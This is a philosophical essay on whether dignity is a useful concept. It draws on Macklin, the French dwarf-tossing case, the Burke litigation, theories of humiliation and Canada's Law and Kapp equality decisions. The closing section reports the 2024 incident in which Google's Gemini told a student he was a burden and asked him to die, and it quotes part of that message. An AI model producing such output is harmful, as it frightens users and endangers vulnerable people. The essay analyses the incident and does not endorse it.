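His use of the word comes close to Macklin's, who equates dignity with respect for persons or their autonomy. Writing about medicine, Macklin (2003) argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise notions or "mere slogans". An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* summarises some of her examples. When people talk about dignity at the end of life, she thinks they want patients to make their own decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Elsewhere the word may stand for confidentiality, or for a ban on discriminatory and abusive practices. She concluded that medical ethics could drop the concept without losing anything.

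Even her end-of-life example is only partly convincing. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* finds two ideas of dignity in the English and French debates, and only one is respect for autonomy. The other is a Kantian respect for humanity.

The dwarf-tossing judgment is a harder case for her. If dignity meant autonomy, the judges would have let a mayor ban a man's chosen work out of respect for his choices, which makes no sense. They obviously meant something else, so not everyone uses "dignity" to mean autonomy.

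Macklin has a good reply, because she can put the judgment in her other category and call it a slogan. On this view, the judges found the show revolting. They had no good evidence that it was dangerous or likely to cause disorder, so they used a solemn word to override a harmless choice, and the ban was simply wrong. French legal history lends her some support. In 1924 the same court had let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene", a verdict that Frydman admitted had aged. (Whether dignity is too vague for judges to apply at all is a separate complaint.)

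This reply may well be right about the ban, but it leaves open whether the customers degraded Wackenheim. Someone can consistently believe that they did and that the mayor should have allowed the tossing, just as someone can find a cartoon contemptuous and still defend a newspaper's right to print it.

We can test whether autonomy explains the judgement about the customers by keeping his choices the same and changing the throwers. Suppose he works in two shows, with the same pay and padding. In one, a pair of acrobats throw him in an act the three have rehearsed. In the other, a queue of drunken strangers pick him up by the handle and throw him. He has freely chosen both jobs, can leave either, and doesn't mind which he does on a given night. Many people will still think that only the second show degrades him. If so, they are responding to something other than his autonomy.

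Macklin could say that the strangers fail to show him "respect for persons", a phrase she already uses alongside autonomy. But then respect for persons has to include more than respect for their choices, and the only disagreement left is whether to call the extra part "dignity". The philosopher Linda Barclay, however, concludes that respecting persons and their autonomy is "not coextensive with treating them with dignity" (quoted in BioEdge, 2026). Her evidence is about patients whom medical staff treat as social inferiors. Staff could obtain such a patient's consent at every step and still talk to him as if he were a nuisance.

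A more familiar objection to Macklin concerns slavery. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out that if respecting people meant only respecting their autonomy, voluntary slavery would not in itself infringe human dignity. A defender of autonomy can object that the slave gives up all his future choices, which makes the example less decisive. Wackenheim kept his future choices, since he could have resigned after any show. His case is therefore a fairer test of Macklin's view, although people's judgements about it are less firm.

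### Overriding a choice without contempt

If harm to dignity is different from harm to autonomy, it should also be possible to override a person's choice without harming their dignity. Peonidis claims that harms to dignity can occur without other moral harms, and vice versa, and gives two examples from his own life. During his military service, an officer ordered him and a few others to run around a courtyard half-naked in the summer heat, holding their rifles over their heads, just to spite them. Another officer soon stopped it, and Peonidis says he suffered nothing but humiliation. Another time, a reckless driver reversed into his parked car, which cost him money but showed him no disrespect.

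Neither example quite separates dignity from autonomy. The soldiers were obeying orders, so the officer interfered with their choices as well as humiliating them. The driver mainly damaged property.

A justified quarantine is a better candidate. Suppose a nurse comes home after treating patients with a dangerous infection, and health officials order her to stay indoors for three weeks. They explain the evidence, pay her wages, let her appeal, and impose the same rule on a government minister who toured the hospital. She considers the risk tiny and objects throughout. The officials have taken away more of her freedom than the mayor took from Wackenheim, who was barred only from performing his act. Yet they don't seem to have attacked her dignity. They would attack the dignity of the hospital's cleaners if they let the minister go and confined only the cleaners, on the ground that cleaners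 are dirty.

This comparison isn't a fair test, because a justified quarantine doesn't wrong the nurse at all, and so can't wrong her by violating her dignity. It sets back her autonomy, but we need a case where someone wrongs her by restricting it. Suppose a careless clerk misreads a date and keeps her indoors for a fourth week. She has a grievance, and the health service owes her an apology and probably some money. But in misreading the date, the clerk expressed nothing about her worth. A theorist who thinks every breach of a right violates dignity will disagree, but must then say that the theft of Sheila's ordinary bicycle violates her dignity too.

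The evidence that dignity can suffer while autonomy doesn't is less secure, at least in Wackenheim's case, because it depends on what the customers' behaviour expressed. Wackenheim, who saw them more closely than any judge did, said he saw nothing shocking in the show. If they treated him as a fellow performer, they didn't violate his dignity and he had nothing to waive. But if they treated him as an amusing object, they violated it with his permission, and he may still have had good reasons to want the job.

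## The unconscious patient: degradation that nobody feels

In the English High Court case *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2004), Mr Justice Munby wrote that treatment can be degrading under Article 3 of the European Convention "whether or not there is awareness on the part of the victim", a passage Etinson quotes. This opposes the view of a sceptic who explains the insulting note left for the cyclist by saying that "harm to dignity" is just a name for the pain of humiliation. On that account, nobody can harm the dignity of a patient who feels nothing.

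Leslie Burke, who brought the case, was conscious. He was 44 and used a wheelchair because a degenerative brain condition was taking away his control of his muscles, though it had not affected his mind. He was going to lose the ability to swallow and would then need food and water through a tube. He did not want to die of thirst, but after reading guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, he feared that doctors might one day decide his life was no longer worth living and stop feeding him.

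Munby expected the end of Burke's illness to have three stages. Burke would at first understand and communicate, then lose the ability to communicate but still understand, and finally fall into a coma, probably for his last few hours. The judge held that withdrawing food and water in either of the first two stages would violate Burke's rights, but he declined to say whether doing so during the coma would. He therefore never applied his general remark about unaware patients to Burke.

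A year later the Court of Appeal, in *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005), set aside all six of the judge's declarations. The appeal judges said that nobody should use a court as a "general advice centre", and strongly advised lawyers against using his 225-paragraph judgment selectively. They also thought Burke had nothing to fear, because a doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by withdrawing food and water against the patient's wishes would have no answer to a murder charge. The Judicial Communications Office's *Judgment Summary* (2005) told the public that the result "does not mean that Mr. Burke has lost". Burke then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which called his application "manifestly ill-founded" in 2006.

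Pattinson, in *Contemporaneous and Advance Requests*, argues that the appeal judges read Munby uncharitably and missed a chance to recognise the rights of vulnerable patients. But the judges didn't discuss Munby's remark about unaware patients. The remark carries little legal weight after their warning, though they gave no reason to think it false.

### The right-thinking bystander

When the victim's reaction can't show whether treatment is degrading, Munby considered it enough that "right-thinking bystanders" would see the treatment as humiliating or debasing the victim. Mason and Laurie (2005) point out in *Personal Autonomy and the Right to Treatment* that he applied this test only to patients who can't make their own decisions. He left competent patients to decide for themselves what suits their dignity, which is what Wackenheim wanted the French courts to let him do.

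Eleven years later the European Court moved in a similar direction. Strasbourg Observers (2015), a blog about the Court, noted that dignity took on an "impersonal character" in the *Bouyid* judgment, so that it became an objective question whether someone had diminished it.

Munby's test is ambiguous about whether the bystander must be real, because he also wrote of treatment that has a degrading effect "on those who witness it". Taken literally, this means that a nurse who mocks an unconscious patient degrades him only if someone else is there to see it. It makes more sense to treat the bystander as imaginary. But then we have to decide what the bystander thinks, and people who seem right-thinking disagree. As Mason and Laurie observe, many people now use "dying with dignity" to mean dying without invasive equipment, while others think that a team of experts struggling to revive a patient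 is recognising his dignity. The test is a good way to stop a carer from pleading that the patient never knew, but it is much less help in deciding which treatments are degrading.

Mason and Laurie would rather go back to the civil law tradition, which equates an attack on dignity with an insult to someone's personality. But they say treatment insults a patient's personality if it is against his interests or his autonomous choice. This test is close to Macklin's view, and it is less useful than the idea of insult itself because it covers too much. A pharmacist who misreads a label and sends up the wrong antibiotic acts against the patient's interests but doesn't insult him.

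### An hour under anaesthetic

Real unconscious patients make poor test cases because carers can't always be sure that a patient is unaware. In the second of Burke's three stages, for example, he would have understood what people said over his bed but been unable to object. A rule against mocking unresponsive patients might therefore exist only to protect those who can hear.

The other difficulty is whether a permanently unconscious patient still has dignity. The Court of Protection's *NW London Clinical v GU* (2021) concerned a man who nearly drowned and whose heart stopped. During several months in hospital abroad in 2014, he showed no sign of awareness of himself or his surroundings. People who think dignity depends on being human will say he still had full dignity, while those who think it depends on the capacity for rational choice may have to say he had none if he had lost that capacity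 permanently.

The case of a patient under general anaesthetic avoids both problems. Suppose Denise is having a hernia repaired. While the surgeon is out of the room, a porter amuses himself by taping a "Vacant" sign from a toilet door to her forehead, then removes it. He never tells anyone. The tape leaves no mark, the operation goes well, and Denise never finds out.

Now suppose the porter had misremembered the hospital's procedure and taped the operating theatre's number to Denise's forehead for the same length of time. She would still have felt nothing. She would have consented to neither sign, so the two cases don't differ in her control over what happened to her. They differ in that the porter treated her as an empty cubicle in the first case and made a clerical error in the second.

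Most people will think that only the first porter did something to Denise's dignity. If they are right, the pain of humiliation can't explain why, because she felt none. The same is true of the senile client whose carer misused a washcloth, although that case is less clear because he was awake and might have felt something.

The first porter acted on his low opinion of Denise, and used her face to do so. That is the reply to a sceptic who might say he is merely a nasty person, like a man with a secret low opinion of his neighbour.

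### Three accounts of humiliation

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone humiliated her. Statman (2000), in *Humiliation, Dignity and Self-respect*, objects that theories linking humiliation to a special dignity of all human beings are too "philosophical" and too far removed from psychology. On his account, a person is humiliated when their self-respect is actually threatened or falls, and self-respect is a matter of how a person actually feels about themselves. Margalit instead requires a sound reason to feel humiliated, and Etinson requires that the person be permitted to feel that way, whatever they actually feel.

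Two more cases help to separate these views. In the first, Colin, an accountant, hears his manager say that the new software is so easy that "even Colin could install it". She means her five-year-old nephew, also called Colin, but the accountant goes home feeling humiliated. In the second, a head chef makes a dishwasher wear a dunce's cap in front of the other staff. She thinks the chef is a ridiculous bully, and she feels no shame.

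| | Denise, who never knows | Colin, who misunderstands | The dishwasher, who refuses shame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statman | Not humiliated | Humiliated | Not humiliated, unless the chef threatened her self-respect |
| Margalit | Humiliated | Not humiliated | Humiliated, with a reason to feel it |
| Etinson | Humiliated | Not humiliated | Humiliated, but free not to feel it |

Statman's verdict on Colin is open to Etinson's objection that people sometimes perceive an insult where there is none. In *The Anatomy of Humiliation and Its Relational Character*, Lindner (2000) says that a supposed humiliation can result from a misunderstanding or a cultural difference, and that people sometimes invent one to make someone else look like the villain. According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, victims can underestimate how bad their situation is as well as exaggerate it.

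But the objection isn't quite fair to Statman. In a passage that Etinson himself quotes, Statman says that the less anyone meant to humiliate people, the less justified they are in feeling humiliated. So he can say that Colin really is humiliated but has no good grounds for it, which seems a sensible description.

Statman's account looks weaker when applied to Denise only if humiliation and degradation are the same thing. Etinson uses the two words interchangeably. If we separate them, we can say that the porter degraded Denise without humiliating her, because humiliation is something a person has to experience. This is probably closer to ordinary speech, since it would be odd to say that Denise was humiliated that morning and had a pleasant afternoon. On this reading, Statman is right about humiliation, but his theory doesn't help the sceptic because it doesn't cover whether people can violate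 someone's dignity without humiliating them.

People can have reasons they don't know about. Someone asleep in a burning house, for example, has an excellent reason to leave it. Margalit can therefore say that Denise was humiliated. The dishwasher is a harder case for him, because if she has a sound reason to feel humiliated and doesn't feel it, she seems to be missing something, like a person who ignores evidence. Etinson worried about placing this burden on victims.

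Margalit could reply that having a reason to feel something doesn't create a duty to feel it. A walker has a reason to be afraid of a bull in a field, but nobody criticises her for staying calm. But if Margalit's "sound reason" requires so little of the dishwasher, it is hard to distinguish from Etinson's permission.

On either version, the dishwasher's reason or permission must come from what the chef did. Colin has neither because nobody did anything to him. So whether the feeling is appropriate depends on the act. Lindner mentions Quinton's objection to Margalit that self-respect "has nothing much to do with humiliation". That goes too far, since humiliated people often do lose self-respect. But the dishwasher kept all of hers, and the chef still attacked her standing in the kitchen.

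### Whether Denise is any worse off

The porter wronged Denise, but it is less clear that he harmed her in the sense of making her life go worse. If welfare is only how life feels from the inside, he didn't, because every moment of her life felt as it would have without the sign. But this theory has trouble with many other cases, such as the worker who never learns that a colleague blocked his pay rise.

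Many philosophers therefore accept that a person's life can go worse without their feeling it. Some think this happens when the world frustrates a person's desires. Denise surely wanted people not to mock her, and the porter frustrated that desire. But suppose another patient has a lifelong and equally strong desire that no left-handed person should ever touch her, and her anaesthetist turns out to be left-handed. He frustrates her desire just as thoroughly, without doing anything to her dignity. (On Feinberg's view, a strong desire wouldn't be enough to give either woman an interest.)

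Conversely, a person can be degraded without having a desire frustrated. Suppose Denise has such a robust sense of humour that she wouldn't have minded the sign. The porter doesn't know this and wouldn't care if he did, so his contempt is the same as in the original case.

A different kind of theory lists things that are good for people whether or not they want or notice them, such as knowledge and friendship. A welfare theorist could add being respected to the list, and there is a reason to do so apart from saving the theory. Imagine a woman whose friends all secretly despise her and are kind to her only because she has a swimming pool. Her life seems to be going worse than that of an equally cheerful woman with real friends.

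This is the most promising way to explain harm to dignity as harm to welfare, but it works better for the woman with the swimming pool than for Denise. The first woman lacks friends, something important that she thinks she has. Denise never had a relationship with the porter, and a minute of a stranger's contempt when she was forty makes almost no difference to how well her ninety years went. If the wrong were only this loss of welfare, it would be very slight, yet a hospital that found out would probably sack the porter.

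The possibility of discovery also can't be what makes secret contempt degrading. Etinson argues that a neighbour's secret racist contempt degrades its target because he would reasonably feel degraded if he discovered it. That may be good evidence of degradation, but he would have nothing to feel degraded about unless the contempt were already an affront. The philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. Likewise, if the porter's joke made Denise's life go worse, this is presumably because he treated her with contempt. The explanation of the welfare harm then refers to the wrong itself, and so fails the test for welfare harms that ruled out inventing an interest for every wrong.

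A broad theory of welfare can therefore count a harm to dignity as a loss of welfare, but that loss doesn't explain what was wrong with the act. Similarly, a bookkeeper records the same loss whether someone stole the cash or dropped it down a drain.

English courts face the same temptation to stretch the idea of welfare. Munby favoured deciding a patient's best interests through a "welfare appraisal in the widest sense", which takes in ethical, social and emotional considerations as well as medical ones. The Court of Appeal thought "best interests" worked best as an objective test, and was easiest to apply when the interests were medical. Under Munby's test, a court could find that mocking an unconscious patient was against her interests. But it would first have to decide that the mockery was ethically objectionable, so the finding wouldn't explain why it was objectionable.

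Unfelt degradation can still be harmful. Suppose the porter had photographed Denise and sent the picture round the hospital. Staff who had laughed at it might have been less attentive to her, and she would have lost standing in a place where she would need care again. As with the pictures of Nora, other people's reactions would have done damage without her knowledge. There were no such reactions in the original story, so "violation" describes what happened to Denise better than "harm" does.

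### What feeling humiliated does to people

For people who are awake, feeling degraded is often most of the damage. Suppose psychologists use scalp electrodes to record volunteers' brain activity while they read short stories and imagine themselves in them. In one of the humiliating stories, an internet date takes one look at you and walks out. Suppose also that the humiliating stories produce stronger brain responses than stories meant to cause anger or shame.

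Such a result would fit the common belief that humiliation is an unusually powerful emotion. But imagining a bad date is very different from being on one, and a large electrical response to a story doesn't show how long the real feeling would last or how it would affect someone's life. The example also shows that people can feel humiliated when their human dignity hasn't been violated. A date who walks out is rude, but hardly anyone would say that he has denied your equal standing as a human being.

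In *The Paradox of Humiliation* (2015), Saulo Fernández, Tamar Saguy and Eran Halperin studied what distinguishes humiliation from similar emotions. Participants read about someone who had received disparaging feedback, and the researchers varied how he reacted to it. When he rejected the feedback as unjust, participants thought he would feel angry. When he took it to heart, they expected emotions such as shame and embarrassment. They identified humiliation in particular when he took the feedback to heart and also thought it unjust. The paradox is that the humiliated person accepts a low view of himself that he believes he doesn't deserve. This part of the research tested how readers understand the emotion, and victims' own reports might be less clear-cut.

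If the finding is right about victims too, it is a problem for Margalit. The chef's message that the dishwasher is worth less than other people is false, and nobody has a sound reason to accept a false message about themselves, though the dishwasher does have a sound reason to be angry. Etinson's permission also faces some difficulty, since it is odd to call a feeling fitting if it involves accepting a falsehood.

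Both philosophers could answer that the chef sent two messages. The first, about her worth, was false. The second, that he had lowered her in front of the whole kitchen, may well have been true. Feeling humiliated could be a fitting response to the second message, as long as it doesn't lead her to believe the first. In practice, people probably do come to believe the first, because the two are hard to keep apart when replaying an embarrassing moment.

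Fernández's research group, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), says that publicity and the perpetrator's power over the victim make humiliation more likely. Power also mattered in *Bouyid*, where it helped to turn a slap into a violation of dignity. The research doesn't confirm that judgment, because it concerns when people are likely to feel humiliated, while the court treated power as something that makes the act itself worse. Denise felt nothing, although the porter had complete power over her.

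This is why experiments on humiliation can't settle whether someone's dignity has been violated. They measure how strongly people react and what they believe about themselves, which are matters of welfare. Colin had the reaction although nobody had violated his dignity, and Denise's dignity was violated although she had no such reaction. Surveys of how people use the word "dignity" wouldn't settle it either. If people connected an insult with dignity more readily when told that the victim felt humiliated than when told she was angry, they might think that the feeling is part of the violation, or they might just take it as a sign that the insult was a bad one.

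The experiments are still useful for assessing how badly a violation has affected someone and what might help them recover, but they would be a poor guide to who has a valid complaint. A court that looked only at the strength of people's feelings would award damages to Colin but not to the dishwasher.

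## Canada's equality test: trying to prove harm to dignity in court

Between 1999 and 2008, people who challenged a Canadian law as discriminatory usually had to show that it demeaned their dignity. Section 15(1) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, guarantees the right to equality and forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. The dignity requirement came from a case about a widow's pension.

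### Nancy Law's pension

Nancy Law was a 30-year-old widow with no disability and no dependent children. For people in her position, the Canada Pension Plan paid a full survivor's pension only to those who were at least 45 when their spouse died. It reduced the pension for each month they were under 45, so a widow of exactly 40 got half, and a widow under 35 got nothing until she reached 65. Law argued that this discriminated against her because of her age.

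In *Law v. Canada (Minister of Employment and Immigration)* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected an equality claim and set out how courts should decide similar ones. A court should ask whether the law treats the claimant differently, whether it does so because of a characteristic such as age, and whether the difference is discriminatory. A difference is discriminatory if it relies on a stereotype or otherwise promotes the view that the claimant is less capable, or less worthy of recognition as a human being or a member of Canadian society. The judges equated this with whether the law demeans the claimant's dignity. They offered the three questions as guidelines, but according to the Library of Parliament (2013), courts often used them as a three-part test.

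The judges wrote that human dignity means a person or group "feels self-respect and self-worth". They connected it with psychological integrity, empowerment and self-determination, and thought that unfair laws harm it by marginalising, ignoring or devaluing people. They also wrote that dignity concerns only how someone "legitimately feels when confronted with a particular law", not the person's status in society as such.

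This definition combines most of the kinds of harm that the earlier cases separate. Losing one's self-respect is a welfare harm, and losing self-determination is an autonomy harm. Devaluing people means lowering their standing, which is what Etinson thinks dignity is about. Yet the judges seem to exclude standing almost as soon as they introduce it.

The word "legitimately" meant that a claimant couldn't win just by saying she felt demeaned. A court had to ask whether a reasonable person with her traits and history, dispassionate and fully informed, would find the law demeaning. The judges put this imaginary person in the claimant's place, unlike the right-thinking bystander in *Burke*, because an ordinary "reasonable person" might share the community's prejudices. But a dispassionate and fully informed Nancy Law would know the government's reasons for the age limits, and judges who found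 those reasons convincing would presumably expect her to agree.

### Four factors

The judges described four factors to help courts decide, and allowed for others. They thought the most compelling would probably be whether the claimant's group already suffered from disadvantage or prejudice. They observed that adults under 45 had not routinely faced the discrimination that some Canadian minorities had.

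Courts should also consider how well the law fits people's real needs. In an earlier case, a province infringed deaf patients' dignity partly by ignoring their need for sign-language interpreters. The judges thought the pension rule fitted those needs well, because finding and keeping a job gets harder with age. Law cited government reports that favoured paying younger spouses, who often need money immediately, but the judges replied that the pension was meant for long-term security.

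A law that helps a worse-off group is less likely to demean the people it leaves out, and this one helped older widows and widowers. Finally, courts should consider how serious the claimant's loss is. The judges doubted that Law would be much worse off in the long run and pointed out that she would get the pension at 65.

The claimant, Law, didn't have to produce surveys or other social science. The judges said that courts could often rely on common knowledge and logical reasoning. In practice, this made a claim depend heavily on what judges found obvious, although it seemed to favour claimants.

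The Women's Court of Canada (2009), an academic project that rewrites equality judgments, reached the opposite result on the same claim. It noted that most people who receive survivor's pensions are women, so refusing them to younger spouses mainly hurts women. It held that, because women face obstacles in supporting themselves, a spouse's death can upset their finances badly enough to impair their ability to live with dignity.

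### The Court changes its mind

According to York University's *Reconsidering Kapp* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected nearly every equality claim it heard after *Law*, often at the dignity stage. Some of those claims may have been weak, so the rejections alone don't prove that the test was flawed. But the judges themselves later acknowledged problems with the test in *Kapp*, a case about salmon fishing.

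In August 1998, the Canadian government let three Aboriginal bands fish for sockeye at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours and sell their catch. Commercial fishers, most of them not Aboriginal, fished in protest during those hours. Prosecutors charged the protesters, who argued that the bands' licence discriminated by race. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in *R. v. Kapp* (2008) because section 15(2) of the Charter protects programmes that aim to improve the conditions of disadvantaged groups.

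Moreau (2018) calls it unexpected that the judges in *R v Kapp* went on to reject the dignity test. All nine accepted the restated test, including one who decided the case on other grounds. York University's *R v Kapp Taking Section 15 Back to the Future* (2008) quotes their reasons for rejecting the dignity test. They considered dignity "an abstract and subjective notion" that remained confusing and difficult to apply even with the four factors. It had also become "an additional burden on equality claimants", although they had meant it as a philosophical improvement.

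Section 1 of the Charter lets a government keep a law that limits people's rights if it can justify the limit. The dignity test burdened claimants partly because those who failed to show an injury to their dignity lost before the government had to justify anything. Nancy Law had shown that her age cost her a pension, but she also had to show an injury to her dignity, which nobody had an agreed way to measure.

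Under the new test, a court asks whether a law draws a distinction on a ground such as race or age, and whether the distinction creates a disadvantage by perpetuating prejudice or stereotyping (also quoted in ABlawg, a Canadian law blog, 2010). The judges described this as "in substance, the same" as the old test. That is partly true, since prejudice and stereotyping were already central in *Law*, but the judges in that case had insisted that a claimant could show an injury to her dignity without proving that any stereotype existed.

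### Unreal, or only hard to prove

In *Law*, nobody disputed the ages or the sums. The judges knew what the pension rule did and had to decide whether it demeaned anyone. In other cases, harm is hard to prove because the evidence is hidden. If a foreman insults a worker when nobody else is there, he has still insulted her, even if a court never learns what he said.

Difficulty of that kind doesn't make a harm unreal either. Carelessness is real, even though two judges who know exactly how a driver behaved may disagree about whether he was careless. A better reason for suspicion is that a court could assess all four factors without thinking about dignity. It could ask whether young widows already suffer from prejudice, whether the age limits fit their needs, whom the law helps and how much the claimant loses, and then decide whether the rule is fair.

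Two pension laws with identical age limits and payments could still differ in whether they harm dignity. One preamble might say that younger people can usually go back to work, and the other that a widow under 35 will soon find another man to keep her. Widows would get the same money and have the same choices under either law, but only the second would demean them. A court could recognise that without measuring anyone's self-respect. But legislators rarely state such attitudes openly, and a court that has to infer an attitude from age limits has far less evidence than one that knows a policeman slapped a boy.

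The same pair of laws shows what was wrong with *requiring* an injury to dignity. Suppose the age limits are unfair because many young widows can't find work. They are equally unfair under both preambles, but the politely worded law might well have survived the old test. Similarly, if the law of theft required victims to prove that the thief despised them, the man who took Sheila's ordinary bicycle would probably go free. That would be a bad law, but we couldn't learn from it whether contempt exists. *Kapp* gives a good reason not to make injury to dignity a condition of every discrimination claim, but it is much weaker evidence that such injuries don't happen.

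Bateman (2012) is more sceptical. He thinks that dignity works mostly as rhetoric in human rights law, and that Canada's test proved unmanageable because it relied largely on claimants' feelings of affront. That explanation fits the wording of the definition better than it fits the results, because claimants would surely have won more cases if their feelings had decided them.

Other scholars tried to repair the test before the Court abandoned it. Leckey (2005), in *Embodied Dignity*, proposed that judges consider what a government's action does to claimants' bodies. This would give courts something definite to examine, and would help a claimant who goes hungry because of a benefit cut. But it mainly measures welfare, and by that measure, almost nothing was wrong with what the porter did to Denise while she was under anaesthetic.

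*Discrimination and Dignity* instead tries to build on what judges had already said about dignity. It also raises a question that the critics need to answer: what is the substance of the "substantive equality" that campaigners had pressed the Supreme Court to protect, rather than merely identical treatment? A court that drops the word "dignity" still has to decide which distinctions treat people as less than equals. In *Kapp*, the judges endorsed the aim of a society that recognises everyone as "equally deserving of concern, respect and consideration", which is most of what *Law* had meant by dignity.

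### Social cruelty

The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni thinks we can explain what is wrong with treating people as inferiors without mentioning dignity. He argues against the belief that human beings are moral equals *because* they have equal dignity. Klug (2023) explains in *Humanity with dignity* that, for Sangiovanni, anyone who believes this must say in what sense people are equal in dignity and what gives them that dignity. He argues that the aristocratic, Christian and Kantian traditions all fail to do so. Aristocratic dignity, for example, varies with a person's conduct, so it can't make everyone equal.

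In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Sangiovanni therefore starts from inequality. He argues that people need to develop and maintain an integral sense of self, roughly a secure idea of who they are and what matters to them. Treating people as moral inferiors is wrong because it prevents this, and he calls such treatment social cruelty. He derives moral equality from the wrongness of this cruelty, so he doesn't need to find a valuable property that all human beings share.

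This describes what happened to al-Rawi at Abu Ghraib very well, since it seems natural to say that his captors attacked his sense of who he was. It can also account for the dishwasher in the dunce's cap, since an attack can be cruel even if it fails. Denise's case is harder because the porter didn't damage her sense of self, and he didn't try to, since he never meant her or anyone else to find out. Sangiovanni could say that the porter was callous without being cruel to her, but that would leave something about the act unexplained.

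His account also wouldn't have made Nancy Law's task easier. Going without a pension seldom threatens anyone's sense of self, and proving that it did would be at least as hard as proving an injury to dignity.

Klug replies that Sangiovanni is wrong to treat dignity as the ground of human rights. It could instead be one right among others, the sum of them all, or, as Klug believes, their purpose. He argues that the Universal Declaration mentions dignity because of the Nazis' crimes, and he reads survivors' testimony to find out what dignity should protect people from. He concludes that it should protect them from "grave hardship", in which a person constantly faces death, lacks what they need to keep up their plans for life, and can make no new plan except to survive. In his view, everyone is born with the same potential for a dignified life, and human rights exist so that people can realise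 it.

This answers Sangiovanni's objection, because an aim doesn't have to be something everyone already has. It also explains how dignity can be fragile. But a shipwrecked sailor on a raft meets all three conditions of grave hardship, though nobody has degraded him, and Mohamed Bouyid met none of them when the policeman degraded him by slapping him. Klug has described a terrible loss of welfare and autonomy, but left out much of what made the camps degrading as well as deadly. He himself quotes the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi on a prisoner whom people called only by the last three digits of his number, and the prisoner's hunger doesn't explain what was wrong with that.

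### The charge of vagueness

Macklin thought medical ethics could do without dignity, and the judges in *Kapp* found it too abstract for a legal test. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, make a similar complaint about debates on artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. A United Nations report links dignity to many worries, including manipulation, discrimination and surveillance. People have appealed to dignity to argue both for and against using robots to care for the elderly.

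Their main argument is a dilemma. If dignity is an inviolable worth that all human beings have, no machine can endanger it. If it is a status that depends on someone's role or behaviour, other people can degrade it, but then a critic has to say what the harm is. They add, as Macklin did, that the word often stands in for a more definite idea, and provokes strong feelings that can end a discussion before anyone has given a reason.

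The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks, and Rueda and colleagues partly admit this. They suggest that people who complain of a violation probably mean that someone ignored dignity the victim still had. A violation needn't involve any loss, as with the slaps in *Bouyid*.

The conflicting appeals to dignity aren't decisive either, and the paper concedes that other ethical principles have the same problem. One old man may prefer to be washed by a robot because he hates a stranger seeing him naked. Another may feel that his family has left him to be washed like a car. Both concerns about dignity are sensible, and the robot may be right for only the first man.

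Klug has a reply to the complaint that there are too many ideas of dignity. He thinks they share a family resemblance, because thinkers as different as Cicero and Kant used the word for a special status that rests on some quality of its bearer. He is probably right, but this wouldn't have helped the judges in *Law*, who already agreed that Nancy Law had a special status and needed to know whether an age limit violated it.

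It is reasonable to ask critics to specify the harm, and they often can. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, and she says that this violates her dignity. She may mean that the software used the wrong salary, which is a complaint about accuracy, or that she can't get on with her plans, which is a complaint about autonomy. Or she may have learned that the bank's staff read appeals from every district except hers, because the manager thinks people there aren't worth talking to. "Dignity" is too vague a word for the first two complaints, but it suits the third, provided she also says what the manager did.

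## A chatbot that insults its user

On 13 November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was doing his homework with the help of Google's chatbot Gemini. According to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024), he had asked about the difficulties older adults face in earning an income after retirement. The conversation was normal until he asked Gemini to verify a fact. It then produced a paragraph that began "This is for you, human" and included the line "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." The paragraph described him as a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended by asking him to die.

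His sister Sumedha was next to him. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes her as saying they were both "thoroughly freaked out" and that she wanted to throw all her devices out the window. She also worried about what the message might have done to someone who was alone and thinking of self-harm. Vidhay said his heart was racing, according to CBS News Detroit's *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*. He later told CBS News the message had scared him for more than a day.

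Google replied that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", and that this was an example. It said that the response had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. But the paragraph was easy to understand, so by "non-sensical" Google may have meant that it had nothing to do with the homework, or that nobody had meant anything by it.

The fright was a welfare harm, and it could have been a grave one for a more vulnerable reader. The message hardly affected Reddy's autonomy, since he could close the window and finish his homework from a book. It is less clear whether the message harmed his dignity. A tutor on a homework helpline who typed the same paragraph would obviously have harmed it, by saying outright what Hampton thought most wrongdoers only imply about their victims' worth. Fridge magnets that fell on the floor and happened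 to spell "please die" would not have, however much they frightened him. The chatbot's greater fluency doesn't settle whether it can insult anyone.

### Why a chatbot might be unable to humiliate

If Margalit is right that only human beings can humiliate, Gemini couldn't have humiliated Reddy, whatever it wrote.

Rainer Forst gives a reason to accept this limit in *The Grounds of Critique* (2011). He argues that to have human dignity is to be owed a justification by others for what they do to you. A natural catastrophe can leave a community poor without violating anyone's dignity. Poverty violates dignity when other people have caused it, or could relieve it and ignore the claims of the poor. On this view, a chatbot is like the catastrophe. If Reddy had typed "Why did you write that?", Gemini would presumably have produced some polite sentences, but it didn't owe him a justification, so it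 couldn't wrong him by refusing to give one.

The way chatbots work also suggests that Gemini did not think little of Reddy. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) explains that a large language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and turns them into lists of numbers. It then calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats. Developers train it further so that it follows instructions and sounds more human. According to the paper, by far the dominant view is that current models have no beliefs, desires or emotions.

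Van der Rijt and colleagues mainly argue that people can degrade themselves by treating chatbots as equals, but they also report the usual view about insults from chatbots, that something outside the moral community lacks the standing to offend anyone's dignity. Their account of offences to dignity helps to explain why. They compare the moral community to other communities, where full members must meet the conditions of entry and also be accepted by the other members. People offend someone's dignity by refusing to accept them as a full member. A man who doesn't belong to a chess club can't vote to expel anyone from it, and a chatbot likewise has no say in who belongs to the moral community.

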